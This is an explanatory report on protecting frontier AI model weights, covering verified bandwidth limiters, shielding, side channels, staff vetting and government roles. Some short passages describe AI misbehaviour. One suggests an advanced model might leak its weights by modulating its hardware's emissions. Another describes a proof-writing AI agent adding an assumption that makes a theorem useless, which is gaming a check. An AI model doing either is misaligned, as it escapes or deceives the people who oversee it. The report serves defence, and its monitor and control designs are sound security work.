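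Removing functions makes verification easier because functions interact. A device with 20 independent on/off options has more than a million configurations, while one with five has 32. Engineers must show that no configuration breaks the property, though they don't have to examine each one separately. An ordinary network switch has remote management, software updates, traffic priorities and many protocols, none of which a data cap needs. Keeping remote updates would add especially to the work, since anyone who can replace the code can replace the behavior that the engineers verified. The proof would then have to cover the update mechanism and the protection of its keys. If the software never changes, the team can do the proof once and keep using it.

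### A rate limiter worked in full

The hardware cap that Thiergart and colleagues want is a good first target for a proof because its job fits in one line. In every interval from time s to time t,

bits sent between s and t ≤ b + r(t − s)

Here r is the long-run rate in bits per second, and b is a burst allowance that lets a whole answer leave at once. Suppose r is 1,000,000 bits per second and b is 100,000 bits.

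The limiter keeps a counter, c, of how many bits it may send right now. It works in ticks of one millisecond, and in each tick it does two things:

1. It adds q = 1,000 bits to c, but never lets c rise above b.
2. It compares the length of the next waiting message with c. If the message fits, the limiter sends it and subtracts its length from c. Otherwise the message waits.

If two 60,000-bit answers arrive while the counter c is full, the first leaves immediately and reduces c to 40,000. The second waits 20 ticks, until c is back up to 60,000.

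To prove that this design meets the specification, engineers look for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. One invariant is that c lies between 0 and b. Refilling can't push c above b because of the ceiling, and sending can't push c below 0 because the limiter compares before it subtracts.

A second invariant connects the counter to the bits that have left. Choose any tick i as a starting point. Let S(i, j) be the number of bits sent after tick i and up to the end of tick j, and let cᵢ and cⱼ be the values of the counter at the end of those ticks. Then

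S(i, j) + cⱼ ≤ cᵢ + q(j − i)

In words, the bits already sent plus the bits still allowed never exceed the initial allowance plus the refills.

The proof is by induction. When j equals i, the limiter has sent nothing since the starting point and both sides equal cᵢ. Now suppose the inequality holds at the end of some tick j. In the next tick, the refill raises the left side by at most q, while the right side rises by exactly q. Sending a message adds its length to S and takes the same amount off the counter, which leaves the left side unchanged. So the inequality also holds at tick j + 1, and by repetition at every later tick. Since cᵢ is at most b and cⱼ is at least 0,

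S(i, j) ≤ b + q(j − i)

This is the specification, with time measured in ticks. The argument does not depend on what the messages contain or who wrote them, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls every computer in the enclave.

The proof also exposes mistakes in the circuit. Suppose a designer subtracts first and compares afterward. A 17-bit counter that holds 40,000 and loses 60,000 wraps around to 111,072 instead of going negative, so the limiter would let the second answer out at once. Testers who send only short answers would miss the error. An engineer attempting the proof would get stuck here, because she couldn't show that c stays at or below b.

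Converting ticks to seconds introduces a subtler problem. If the first answer leaves at the very end of its tick and the second at the very start of the tick 20 later, they are only slightly more than 19 milliseconds apart. The limiter would then have sent 120,000 bits in an interval for which the formula allows about 119,000. Setting the counter's ceiling to 99,000, one refill below b, fixes this. The extra thousand bits hardly matter here, but a reviewer relying on an informal argument would probably have missed them, and other mistakes of this type can be much more serious.

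### What the proof leaves open

The theorem covers one device, a limiter that counts the bits passing through it. Data could still leave uncounted through a second cable around the limiter, a radio signal from a processor inside the enclave, or the pauses between messages. Any of these would defeat the owner's purpose without contradicting the theorem. Each channel needs its own protection, and someone has to list them, because a proof checker cannot detect a channel that is missing from the model.

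The theorem also assumes that a tick lasts a millisecond. Ordinary clock error is harmless, since a clock that runs fast by 50 parts per million would shorten a 185-day theft by about 13 minutes. But if the limiter takes its timing from equipment inside the enclave, an attacker who doubles the frequency doubles the rate the limiter allows. The limiter should therefore have its own oscillator that the enclave cannot control.

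Restarts are easy to overlook. If the counter starts full after each loss of power, an attacker who can restart the device every 10 milliseconds gets 100,000 bits each time, or 10 megabits per second, which is ten times the cap. Starting the counter at zero solves this. The proof still works because a drop to zero only makes the left side of the inequality smaller.

Finally, the factory might deliver a chip that differs from the verified design. A limiter needs far fewer transistors than an accelerator, so the owner could have it made with an older process whose larger features are easier to inspect. The owner could also put two limiters from different factories in series, as the draft's design does with encryptors.

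### What engineers have verified, and at what effort

The usual benchmark for such proofs is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009, its developers at the Australian research institute NICTA reported the first complete proof that it behaves as specified. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C code. It took around 20 person-years, compared with a little over two to design and write the kernel, and uncovered more than 100 defects that testing had missed.

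This works out to 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 435 lines of code per person-year. At the same rate, a million lines of server software would take about 2,300 person-years, and probably more, since larger systems have more parts that interact. A few hundred lines, perhaps enough for a limiter, would take months. The seL4 figure somewhat overstates the effort a second project would need, because about half the work went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. The developers thought they could verify a similar kernel in about six person-years.

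The first seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler and proved that the kernel can keep programs from passing information to each other, except through timing. That exception is serious for a facility where side channels are a concern.

DARPA later tried formal methods on military vehicles in a program called HACMS. Hackers hired to attack a quadcopter running the new software failed to take it over. This is better evidence than a proof alone, because the hackers could also attack the proof's assumptions. But a small team working for weeks falls far short of an OC5 operation.

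Several later projects come closer to what a secure datacenter needs. In 2022, MIT researchers presented Knox, a method for verifying the circuit and software of small hardware security modules together. They proved what each device's wires reveal at every clock cycle, so the proofs also cover leaks through timing. Knox is the closest existing work to the inference device RAND asked for in 2024. But the devices they verified did simple jobs, such as returning a stored secret to someone who enters the right PIN, and a language model does far more computation.

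Verified cryptography is further along. Firefox has used code from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, for years. VeriSMo is a verified security module for confidential virtual machines, which run inside a CPU's TEE. Any proof about such a module assumes the processor's own protections work, so it would not rule out a physical attack like Battering RAM.

### Which parts of an AI system are realistic targets

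The formal-methods company Galois wrote in *Formal methods + AI* (2024 or earlier) that the vast majority of machine-learning models "simply do not lend themselves to formal verification". The first obstacle is that nobody has a formal specification of a helpful answer, or of one that gives no help to someone building a weapon, so there is nothing precise to prove.

Kathleen Fisher, who founded HACMS, described a way around this in an interview with MIRI. In a Simplex architecture, which she discussed mainly in connection with avionics, a monitor watches an intelligent system and switches control to a basic one if the intelligent system seems about to leave its safe limits. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switching code and the basic system, but not the intelligent system. A datacenter's fallback can be simpler than an aircraft's, which must be able to fly, because the datacenter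 can just stop sending data. An SIDC's users are supposed to tolerate such interruptions anyway.

The same reasoning applies to weight theft. The limiter's theorem holds for any model, however capable or badly behaved. *AI Security Priorities* lists other such properties, such as confining an AI agent to approved systems and controlling which resources a process may read or write. It argues that securing only what people can formally define would still remove many of the ways an agent could exploit the system.

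| Component | Property to prove | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limiter | No interval exceeds the limit | Good, because the device is small and fixed |
| Gateway between realms | Only messages in the permitted form pass | Good if the format is simple |
| Key service | Only an approved, attested program gets the key | Good, though a forged attestation would still defeat it |
| Kernel that separates programs | No program can reach another's memory | Engineers have done this, assuming that the hardware works |
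| Accelerator's firmware | Only an approved sequence of operations runs | Plausible, but needs the manufacturer's code |
| Inference server | Answers match what the model should compute | A current research project |
| Complete commercial accelerator | No operation exposes the weights | Poor, because the design is huge and secret |
| The model itself | Answers are harmless | None at present, for lack of a specification |

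Work on accelerators has stayed cautious. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) examines NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design, but deliberately covers only the block where configuration requests enter the chip. This is a sensible place to start, because engineers can look for unauthorized requests there before they affect other parts of the chip. The survey also finds that the field still lacks good ways to describe accelerators for security verification and reliable reference answers for judging whether a tool has found the right problems.

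The owner of a facility can't prove that a commercial GPU behaves as specified without access to its circuit design. The manufacturer would have to share the design, or do the proof itself and let outsiders check it. The first verified parts of a real facility will therefore probably be ones the owner commissions, such as the limiter and the gateways.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL that aims to build an inference server with machine-checked proofs. The specification is a mathematical function, and the team wants to prove that a fast implementation computes it. This is hard because fast servers use many optimizations. They spread each request's working data over scattered blocks of memory, reuse earlier work when two prompts begin the same way, and let new requests join a batch that is already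 running. A mistake in any of these could give a user the wrong answer or another user's data.

Keystone has only recently begun, but if it succeeds, it would also help prevent the theft of model weights. An attacker couldn't hide weights in a server's answers if the server provably sent only what the model computes. The proof would have to cover the random numbers the server uses to choose among likely words, because an attacker who controls those numbers can hide data in the choices.

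### Proofs written by AI

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted verification, lists seL4 among the landmark projects that took expert teams years. Such experts are scarce, and *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* suggests that philanthropists help increase both the number of experts and the number of systems each can secure. AI might let each expert secure many more systems, because finding a proof takes a long search but checking one is mechanical. An unreliable model can therefore try thousands of ideas while the checker rejects the bad ones. ARIA, the British research agency that funds Keystone, writes in the call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets the goal of using AI to build high-assurance systems, including secure software and hardware, at a speed and scale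 out of reach today.

The evidence on cost is promising but comes from very few projects. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one formal-methods specialist used a fleet of AI agents to build a verified stack and recorded the expense and errors. The paper concludes that, at the speed AI works, machine verification is economical and even essential to productivity, whereas proof used to be seen as an extra cost. This makes sense because agents can produce code faster than anyone can read it. But the paper doesn't claim that people without the specialist's expertise would get the same results. The project is evidence that AI can multiply an expert's output, but not that it can replace the expert.

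RAND's June 2026 study, *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, considers whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, and RAND's Center on AI, Security and Technology is funding a practical trial. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the project, in which Galois and the company Math, Inc. will attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel. These lines implement the handshake in which two machines agree on keys for WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network links. The work would take almost three person-years at seL4's rate, but the companies aim to finish it much faster. They chose code that people already use, which is harder to verify than a program written to be verified. If the project succeeds, it will prove that the code follows the protocol and is free of memory errors.

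Besides saving money, AI that could repair a proof within hours might let a laboratory verify each change to the code in its Weight Enclaves, so researchers would give up less flexibility for security. Nobody has shown that AI can do this for a system of that size.

The main objection is that AI speeds up the proof, but the specification still needs human judgment. *Accountable partial understanding* accepts that AI can suggest specifications and invariants, but says people must be able to inspect the resulting evidence independently. An agent under pressure to finish might add an assumption that makes the theorem easy to prove but useless. For the limiter, it could assume that no message is longer than the counter. The checker would then accept the proof with the subtract-first mistake still in the circuit, because the assumption excludes the only case where that mistake matters.

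A foreign intelligence service could do the same on purpose. If it tampered with the AI that writes the proofs, the checker would catch false steps but not a weakened specification. People outside the AI's control have to read the theorem and its assumptions, and they should run more than one proof checker in case someone has tampered with one. They can also damage the design deliberately, for example by removing the counter's ceiling, and confirm that the proof then fails. For the limiter, they would read about a page instead of a long proof. An inference server's specification would be far longer, and the reviewers would need to understand both AI systems and formal methods, which few people do.

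## Constructing and staffing the building

A verified rate limiter is useful only if nobody runs a second cable around it or carries a drive out of the building. The building and its staff must prevent both, and the building must also block signals that escape through walls, pipes and power lines. The US government has no standard for this yet. NIST's July draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, its power and cooling controls and its personnel to a separate initiative. FAI found that, outside classified settings, datacenter standards rarely recommend enough protection against escaping signals. Thiergart and colleagues therefore adapt ICD 705's rules for SCIFs, applying them to protected models and secrets instead of classified information.

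### From the site to the rack

The site determines which government controls the surrounding territory. IAPS expects energy and permitting constraints to push many AI datacenters outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recommends asking which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. Weights that need SL5 should probably stay in the developer's home country, because a foreign host government might seize the building or fail to defend it. A developer could still serve less sensitive models from abroad.

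The site also determines how close an outsider can get. In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so moving the fence from 50 to 500 meters away weakens the signal at the fence 100-fold. This is 20 decibels (dB) of protection without any metal shielding, since every 10 dB is a factor of ten. An office in San Francisco, which the draft allows on the SL5 Network, lacks this protection if a spy can rent the floor above.

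Thiergart and colleagues divide the area inside the fence into Red Zones, which hold the SL5 Network, and Black Zones, which have no network path to protected information. A building can contain both. Visitor offices and much of the cooling plant could be in a Black Zone, where contractors can work without an escort.

| Layer | Requirement in the draft | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Outer layers | Could include a fence, building access controls and controlled areas around the Red Zone | Intruders reaching the Red Zone unnoticed |
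| Walls, floor and ceiling | A continuous enclosure without gaps | Entry through a false ceiling or raised floor |
| Sound insulation | Sound Group 3 or 4, ratings for how well a wall muffles speech | Eavesdropping |
| Windows | None, or sealed and shielded ones where safety codes require them | Cameras, and signals sent by light or radio |
| Entry vestibules | Interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors against tailgating | Following an employee in, or using a colleague's badge |
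| Alarms | Sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside | Break-ins, and insiders entering when nobody should be there |
| Radio shielding | A barrier to radio signals around the Red Zone | Emissions that reveal data, and hidden transmitters |
| Power conditioning | Dedicated equipment between the Red Zone and its power supply | Inferring the chips' activity from the power line |
| Protected conduits | Hardened, alarmed channels for cables leaving the Red Zone | Someone tapping a cable between buildings |
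| Shielded racks | 100 dB of shielding from 1 kHz to 10 GHz | A receiver hidden inside the building |

The alarm rules require guards to respond within 15 minutes if staff lock secrets in approved containers whenever the room is empty (closed storage), and within 5 minutes if the secrets are accessible outside them (open storage). Accelerators can't run inside a document safe, so a datacenter almost certainly counts as open storage. Even five minutes may be too long. A fast solid-state drive writes about 10 gigabytes a second, so an intruder who found a readable 2-terabyte copy of the weights could copy it in a little over three minutes. The walls therefore have to delay intruders after the first alarm, and encryption has to keep them from finding a readable copy. Guards probably have to be on site, though they can stay outside the Red Zone.

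The conduit rule for ordinary SCIFs covers only unencrypted traffic, whereas Thiergart and colleagues require conduits for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. This makes it harder for a spy to record traffic now and break the encryption later. But nobody can run an alarmed conduit to a city 1,000 kilometers away, and the draft's overview mentions conduits only for "nearby connections". If the rule stays as written, a researcher in a distant office couldn't query a model in an enclave.

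The draft also bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones. The rule is aimed at conferencing equipment, but read literally it would also ban security cameras among the racks. The operator would then have to rely on motion sensors, access logs and the presence of a second person.

### Applying SCIF rules to a hall of accelerators

A SCIF is often an office or a conference room, but a datacenter hall that draws 100 megawatts turns nearly all of that power into heat, which has to leave through walls that are supposed to have no gaps. Cooling the hall with air that warms by 15°C takes about 5,500 cubic meters of air a second. At 5 meters a second, that air needs about 1,100 square meters of openings to enter and the same area to leave. Water that warms by 10°C can remove the same heat through one incoming and one outgoing pipe, each about 1.2 meters wide. A 300-megawatt hall would need three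 times the airflow or water flow. Liquid cooling therefore makes it much more practical to shield a large hall.

A heat exchanger at the wall can transfer heat from the water inside the Red Zone to a second loop that runs to cooling towers in a Black Zone, so the inside water doesn't have to leave. But pipes and water can still carry electrical signals and sound. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) recommends connecting the pipes and the water to the enclosure's electrical ground, and routing every opening through a conduit with at least two right angles. The paper is about how inspectors could stop a datacenter's owner from secretly communicating with it in violation of a treaty. The same physics applies to spying, but the recommendations come from a three-week literature survey and nobody has tested the complete design.

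Power lines are harder to block than pipes, because any filter has to let the power through. According to MIRI, commercial TEMPEST filters typically still pass some signals in the kilohertz range. One research group sent 1 kilobit a second over a power line using only software that varied a processor's power consumption. That is below the limit of 6.3 kilobits a second that would protect 2 terabytes of weights for five years, so one such leak is a minor threat to the weights. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second, and a thief who already had the encrypted file would need only the key. The builders could give the key service its own filtered power supply, separate from the accelerators' supply.

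Several Red Zones may also share power, cooling and fire suppression, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open how well builders must isolate these systems. A shared system can carry signals between zones, and its failure can stop all of them at once. FAI warns that the computers controlling such equipment become more important targets when the attacker is a state. Switching off the cooling would only inconvenience the users of an SIDC, who accept interruptions, but it would be a serious breach for a laboratory that treats availability as a security goal.

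A large datacenter may need thousands of construction workers, any of whom could hide a cable or transmitter in a wall before the alarms are working. The owner could have contractors finish the shell, main pipes and power supply first. It could then photograph the walls before anyone closes them and bring in a smaller, vetted crew to install the shielding, conduits and racks. Expanding later would create the same risk next to a hall that is already running, so it makes sense to build the shell for later halls at the start.

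### Shielding the building, the room or the rack

A concrete wall is not enough to contain radio signals. MIRI cites an experiment in which researchers used ordinary memory chips to send 100 kilobits a second through 15 centimeters of concrete, a rate about 16 times the five-year cap. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying the emissions of the hardware it runs on.

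The amount of shielding needed follows from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. Suppose a hidden transmitter uses a band 1 gigahertz wide and, without shielding, its signal would reach a spy's receiver at 1,000 times the noise power. The thief wants to send a 2-terabyte model that he has compressed 16-fold.

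| Shielding | Highest possible rate | Shortest time to leak the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 gigabits per second | Under 2 minutes |
| 60 dB | 1.4 megabits per second | 8 days |
| 80 dB | 14 kilobits per second | 2.2 years |
| 100 dB | 140 bits per second | 220 years |

These are theoretical limits for an unusually strong transmitter, and a real leak would be much slower. But they show why it is hard to decide how much shielding to require. Thiergart and colleagues set 100 dB for racks in Weight Enclaves that process protected models, following NSA specification 94-106, but list whether less would be enough as an open question. In this example, 80 dB of shielding would not protect the weights for five years. If the fence were 500 meters away instead of 50, the added distance would weaken the signal by another 20 dB and make up the difference.

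A reduced shielding requirement might be most acceptable at low frequencies. Low-frequency signals penetrate metal more easily, but they can't carry much data, so they are a greater risk to cryptographic keys than to model weights. At higher frequencies the full requirement looks achievable, since MIRI reports that some enclosures built to the NSA specification reached 100 dB of attenuation in tests between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz.

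The builder also has to decide what to put the shield around:

| Shield | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole building | One barrier with few doors, and technicians can work freely inside | Must admit all the power and cooling; does nothing against a receiver inside |
| Room or pod (a group of racks) | Separates an enclave from the rest of the building, with few doors | Devices inside can communicate with each other unnoticed |
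| Single rack | Protects against a receiver in the next aisle | Every rack needs its own door, power filters and cooling connections, and every repair opens the shield |

Shielding racks individually takes a similar amount of metal to shielding the room that holds them. Enclosing 1,000 typical racks takes about 9,400 square meters, compared with about 7,300 for a 50 by 60 meter hall that holds them. Shielding the racks is more expensive because it requires 1,000 doors and sets of filters instead of a few. Staff also have to check the doors for worn seals, since a worn seal on any of them would weaken the shielding.

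Thiergart and colleagues call for a shielded perimeter and shielded racks. They are unsure whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building to isolate it from its neighbors. MIRI's design encloses groups of eight racks in cheap sheet metal and adds sensors that detect transmissions and jammers that drown out any remaining signal with noise. MIRI estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent as much as the accelerators and their equipment. But the design tolerates a leak of a few kilobits a second, about as much as the five-year cap allows for all outgoing data. It also relies on the owner fearing detection, whereas a foreign intelligence service can try again after one of its devices is found.

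For a large training cluster, where repairs are frequent, a well-shielded room seems to be the best main barrier. Shielded racks are easier to justify in a small SIDC or around the machines that hold the keys.

### Drones and armed attackers

Most SCIF rules aim to keep out people who want to enter or listen, but a hostile state may only want to destroy the building. On March 1, 2026, in response to a US and Israeli assault, Iranian drones "directly struck" two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third datacenter, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that about 60 AWS services in the region were down or degraded. Kahn (2026),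 in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, described outages in banking and payments. AWS warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that Iran's state-controlled Fars news agency claimed the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify the site's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Whether or not the Bahrain site had such a role, an SIDC that runs models for national security agencies clearly would, so it would probably be a more attractive target than a commercial datacenter.

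A drone strike can make model weights easier to steal by opening a hole in the wall, disabling the alarms and bringing in unvetted firefighters and repair crews. The owner should plan for this. If the power fails, the accelerators lose the readable copy of the weights in their memory, and the key service can be set to withhold the decryption key until two custodians have checked the building. Firefighters can't wait for escorts, so staff would have to inspect every area the firefighters entered before restarting.

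A private operator can build vehicle barriers and strong walls, employ armed guards, bury cables, install sensors that detect approaching drones, and place transformers far enough apart that one explosion doesn't destroy them all. But in the United States, a private company generally may not jam drones or shoot them down, and no company could stop a missile attack by itself. RAND's 2024 list of attacks also includes a military takeover, which guards could only delay. Nevo wants the Defense Department to be involved in the physical security of a full-scale SL5 facility. The SL5 draft does not cover armed or aerial attack, so its physical requirements are incomplete for a facility that a state might bomb.

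The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI datacenters the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, under the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with federal minimum standards for physical security. These standards would help against saboteurs on the ground but wouldn't provide air defense. The paper also calls for more datacenters for redundancy, since demand for AI computing exceeds supply.

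Redundancy is difficult for an SL5 facility. After the March strikes, Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, but the owner of a model that may run only inside a Weight Enclave would need a second enclave ready. A cheaper precaution is to store an encrypted copy of the weights in a distant vault, with the key elsewhere, though the model couldn't run again until the owner had rebuilt the datacenter. Repairs could also be slow. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that China, which makes many of the generators and transformers, would probably delay replacements if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Buying spare transformers at the start and storing them away from the site would therefore be sensible.

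### Who may go in

To make it harder for a state to place a spy on the staff, Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1: ordinary company access | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement and acknowledgment of monitoring |
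| SenL-2 | Disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and references | Two-person approval of critical operations; notice of travel |
| SenL-5: custodians of the weights | Interviews, repeat screening every 13 months and intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

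The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the form that applicants for US security clearances fill out. A private employer can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. It might discover debts or a false degree, but not a meeting with a foreign agent that only an intelligence service knows about. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is inherently limited and list as an open question whether SL5 requires government help.

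Employment and privacy laws also limit what operators can do. California, where several leading developers are based, regulates background investigations and the use of employees' personal data. Illinois regulates biometric data such as fingerprints, which an entry vestibule might use. The draft leaves open whether its monitoring is feasible in such states, and how to screen foreign citizens and staff abroad to an equivalent standard. Restrictions on departing custodians may also be hard to enforce in California, which voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Nevo thinks better screening might require exceptions in employment law, for which US nuclear regulation offers a precedent.

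Vetting will miss some spies, so the draft's two-person rules also limit what anyone can do alone. Under the rule for being in a Red Zone, a colleague at the rack can see someone plug in a device but may not notice a harmful command. The rule for operations on the weights requires a second person's approval, so that person can block the command, though this doesn't prevent someone from plugging in a device.

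If a facility has 30 custodians, each with an independent 1 percent chance of secretly working for a foreign service, the chance that at least one is a spy is about 26 percent, but the chance that at least two are is under 4 percent. The two would also have to be assigned to the same task, which is why the NIST text reproduced in the draft suggests rotating the duty. In practice, requiring two custodians for a task helps less than these figures imply, because a service that has placed one spy can use him to recruit or recommend another.

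Keeping two people present at all times takes a lot of staff. Covering one position around the clock takes about five people, allowing for weekends and leave, so keeping two custodians in one Red Zone takes about ten. A site with several Red Zones would reach the limit that some of RAND's experts wanted on the number of people with access to the weights, which was in the low tens. The draft could reduce the staff needed by requiring two people only when someone is inside.

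Custodians must also spend time escorting everyone else, even SenL-4 staff and vendors' technicians, whose activities the facility logs. An escort is much less useful if she can't tell a routine repair from sabotage, so some custodians have to be hardware specialists. Staff may also notice a change in a colleague's behavior. The draft's insider-threat program combines information from the security, legal and personnel departments, and can suspend someone's access if there are warning signs. According to the NIST text, some insider crimes follow a pattern of resentment and conflict at work, but using personnel records raises privacy concerns.

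An SIDC with the minimal staff that Comer and Young propose would need fewer shifts and escorts. The operator could lock the hall with nobody inside, keep the guards outside, and send in a pair of custodians only for planned work. The operator would still have to vet the custodians, but each would have fewer opportunities to do harm. How well this works depends on how often equipment breaks.

### Replacing one failed accelerator

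If an accelerator in a Weight Enclave stops responding, two custodians first move the rack's work to other machines and cut its power, because opening the shielded door while the chips are running would let their emissions out. They then wait several minutes for the accelerator's memory to lose its contents.

The custodians fetch a spare from the secure store, where it has been since inspectors checked it along with the original order. They compare its serial number and seals with the records. They use tools that never leave the Red Zone, and they leave their phones outside. If they need the manufacturer's technician, one of them meets him at the vestibule and stays with him. He leaves his laptop behind and runs his diagnostics on a facility computer.

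After the exchange, the custodians close the rack and test its shielding. MIRI describes a simple test in which a transmitter sits inside the enclosure and a receiver outside measures how much signal gets through. The new accelerator then starts up and sends its attestation. Two people add its identity to the key service's list and remove the old accelerator's. The key service sends the new accelerator the key for the weights only after that.

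The failed accelerator is harder to deal with. The manufacturer might want it back to honor the warranty or investigate the fault, but the accelerator's permanent storage may contain keys. Even a chip designed to erase its keys when it detects tampering may be too damaged to erase them, and the owner may have no way to check. The draft has no specific rule for disposal. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions are to incorporate existing government baselines.

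The safest rule is that no accelerator leaves the Red Zone intact. When an accelerator fails, the custodians seal it in a numbered container and record its serial number. Specialists take some of the failed accelerators apart to look for tampering, because an attacker might cause failures on purpose to bring technicians and new parts into the building. Two people then watch a machine shred each one with its memory and circuit board, and check its serial number off the list before the fragments leave. The manufacturer receives a description of the fault instead of the part, so the owner has to negotiate a warranty that doesn't require returns.

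If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, a laboratory with 100,000 of them would go through this procedure about 14 times a day. The operator of an SIDC could instead switch off failed accelerators and open the hall only once a quarter to replace them all. By the end of each quarter, 1.25 percent of the accelerators would have failed. If each failure disabled a whole server with eight accelerators, nearly 10 percent of the servers would be out of service. The operator could make up for this by buying about a tenth more servers than it needs.

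## Dividing the work between government and cloud companies

A company can buy shielding, alarms and spare accelerators, but it needs a government to give its technicians security clearances and to permit it to shoot down a drone. Governments don't design accelerators or train frontier models, so most advocates of SL5 want governments and companies to work together, though they disagree about who should own the facility.

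### What each side can supply

| Contribution | Supplier | Why the other side can't easily replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Government | Investigators can use intelligence records that employers never see |
| Threat intelligence | Government | Agencies learn about planned attacks by spying on the attackers |
| Restricted anti-tamper technology | Government | Agencies have kept some of it from industry |
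| High-grade encryptors | Government | The NSA certifies them only for government users and their contractors |
| Guarded sites | Government | Military bases and nuclear laboratories already have fences and guards |
| Armed protection | Government | Private guards can't stop a military attack |
| Accelerators | Companies | Chip companies and hyperscalers own the designs |
| Operating skill | Companies | Their staff already run clusters of hundreds of thousands of accelerators |
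| Frontier models | Companies | Developers own the weights and know how the models behave |
| Capital | Companies | They can commit money without waiting for a legislature |

Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, argues that governments have the best attackers, while most of the best defenders work for companies such as Google and Microsoft. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, and used to work on security at Anthropic. He thinks a secure facility needs the government's attackers to test it. Commercial testers can look for software flaws, but they can't legally plant a spy on the staff or break into a supplier's network, so a company that passes their tests still doesn't know how it would fare against a state.

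Governments have also failed to protect their own secrets. Ladish cites the F-35 fighter jet, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into the less secure companies on the project and using them to reach others. Each additional partner in a secure datacenter similarly gives attackers another organization to target.

Chinese state hackers also stole 22 million US government personnel records. Applicants for security clearances must disclose debts, foreign contacts and past relationships, so these records can help a spy blackmail them. Under the SL5 draft, staff would fill out a similar form. The facility's owner would then hold files on the people who guard the weights, and would need to protect those files almost as carefully as the weights.

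Government help also depends on companies reporting security incidents. According to IAPS, OpenAI didn't notify the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without links to a foreign government. An intelligence agency would have been better placed to judge that. In return, Nevo wants intelligence agencies to report regularly on threats to AI systems and to speed up security clearances for key company staff so they can read the reports.

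Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate the agencies for two to three years. The NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA would give companies better methods for auditing their software, which can contain billions of lines of code. DARPA would develop tools that rewrite insecure programs without changing what they do. Nevo thinks each measure would be useful even if the government never organized a joint program.

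### Whether companies spend too little

The theft of a model's weights would hurt the company that trained it, its competitors, and national security. IAPS expects companies to underinvest in security because they don't bear the harm to others. Suppose a security measure costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, and a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion. On average, the measure would save society $6 billion, but only $1 billion of that would go to the company, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

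Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a company's model and saves it for a war. The company loses almost nothing, because its peacetime profits don't suffer. Nevo also blames competition, because a company that spends heavily on security has less money for chips and research than a rival that doesn't. Ladish expects some companies to hold back on security even if a few put everything they have into it.

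The largest companies could probably afford much more. IAPS found that US operators of AI datacenters increased their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024 and were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on AI datacenters. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. But most of the companies' spending pays for capacity that earns revenue, and their public accounts don't show how much goes to security. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said the estimate wasn't well calibrated. If he is right, even a rich company would struggle to keep up with rivals that didn't pay for SL5.

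Companies spend more on security as their models become more valuable. In 2022, Anthropic's security team was Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. By early 2024, it had a few dozen people and planned to double. Ladish thinks ordinary incentives could bring companies to SL3, and some to SL4. In 2025, companies publicly committed to no more than that. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for a similar danger. Both may have tightened their plans since.

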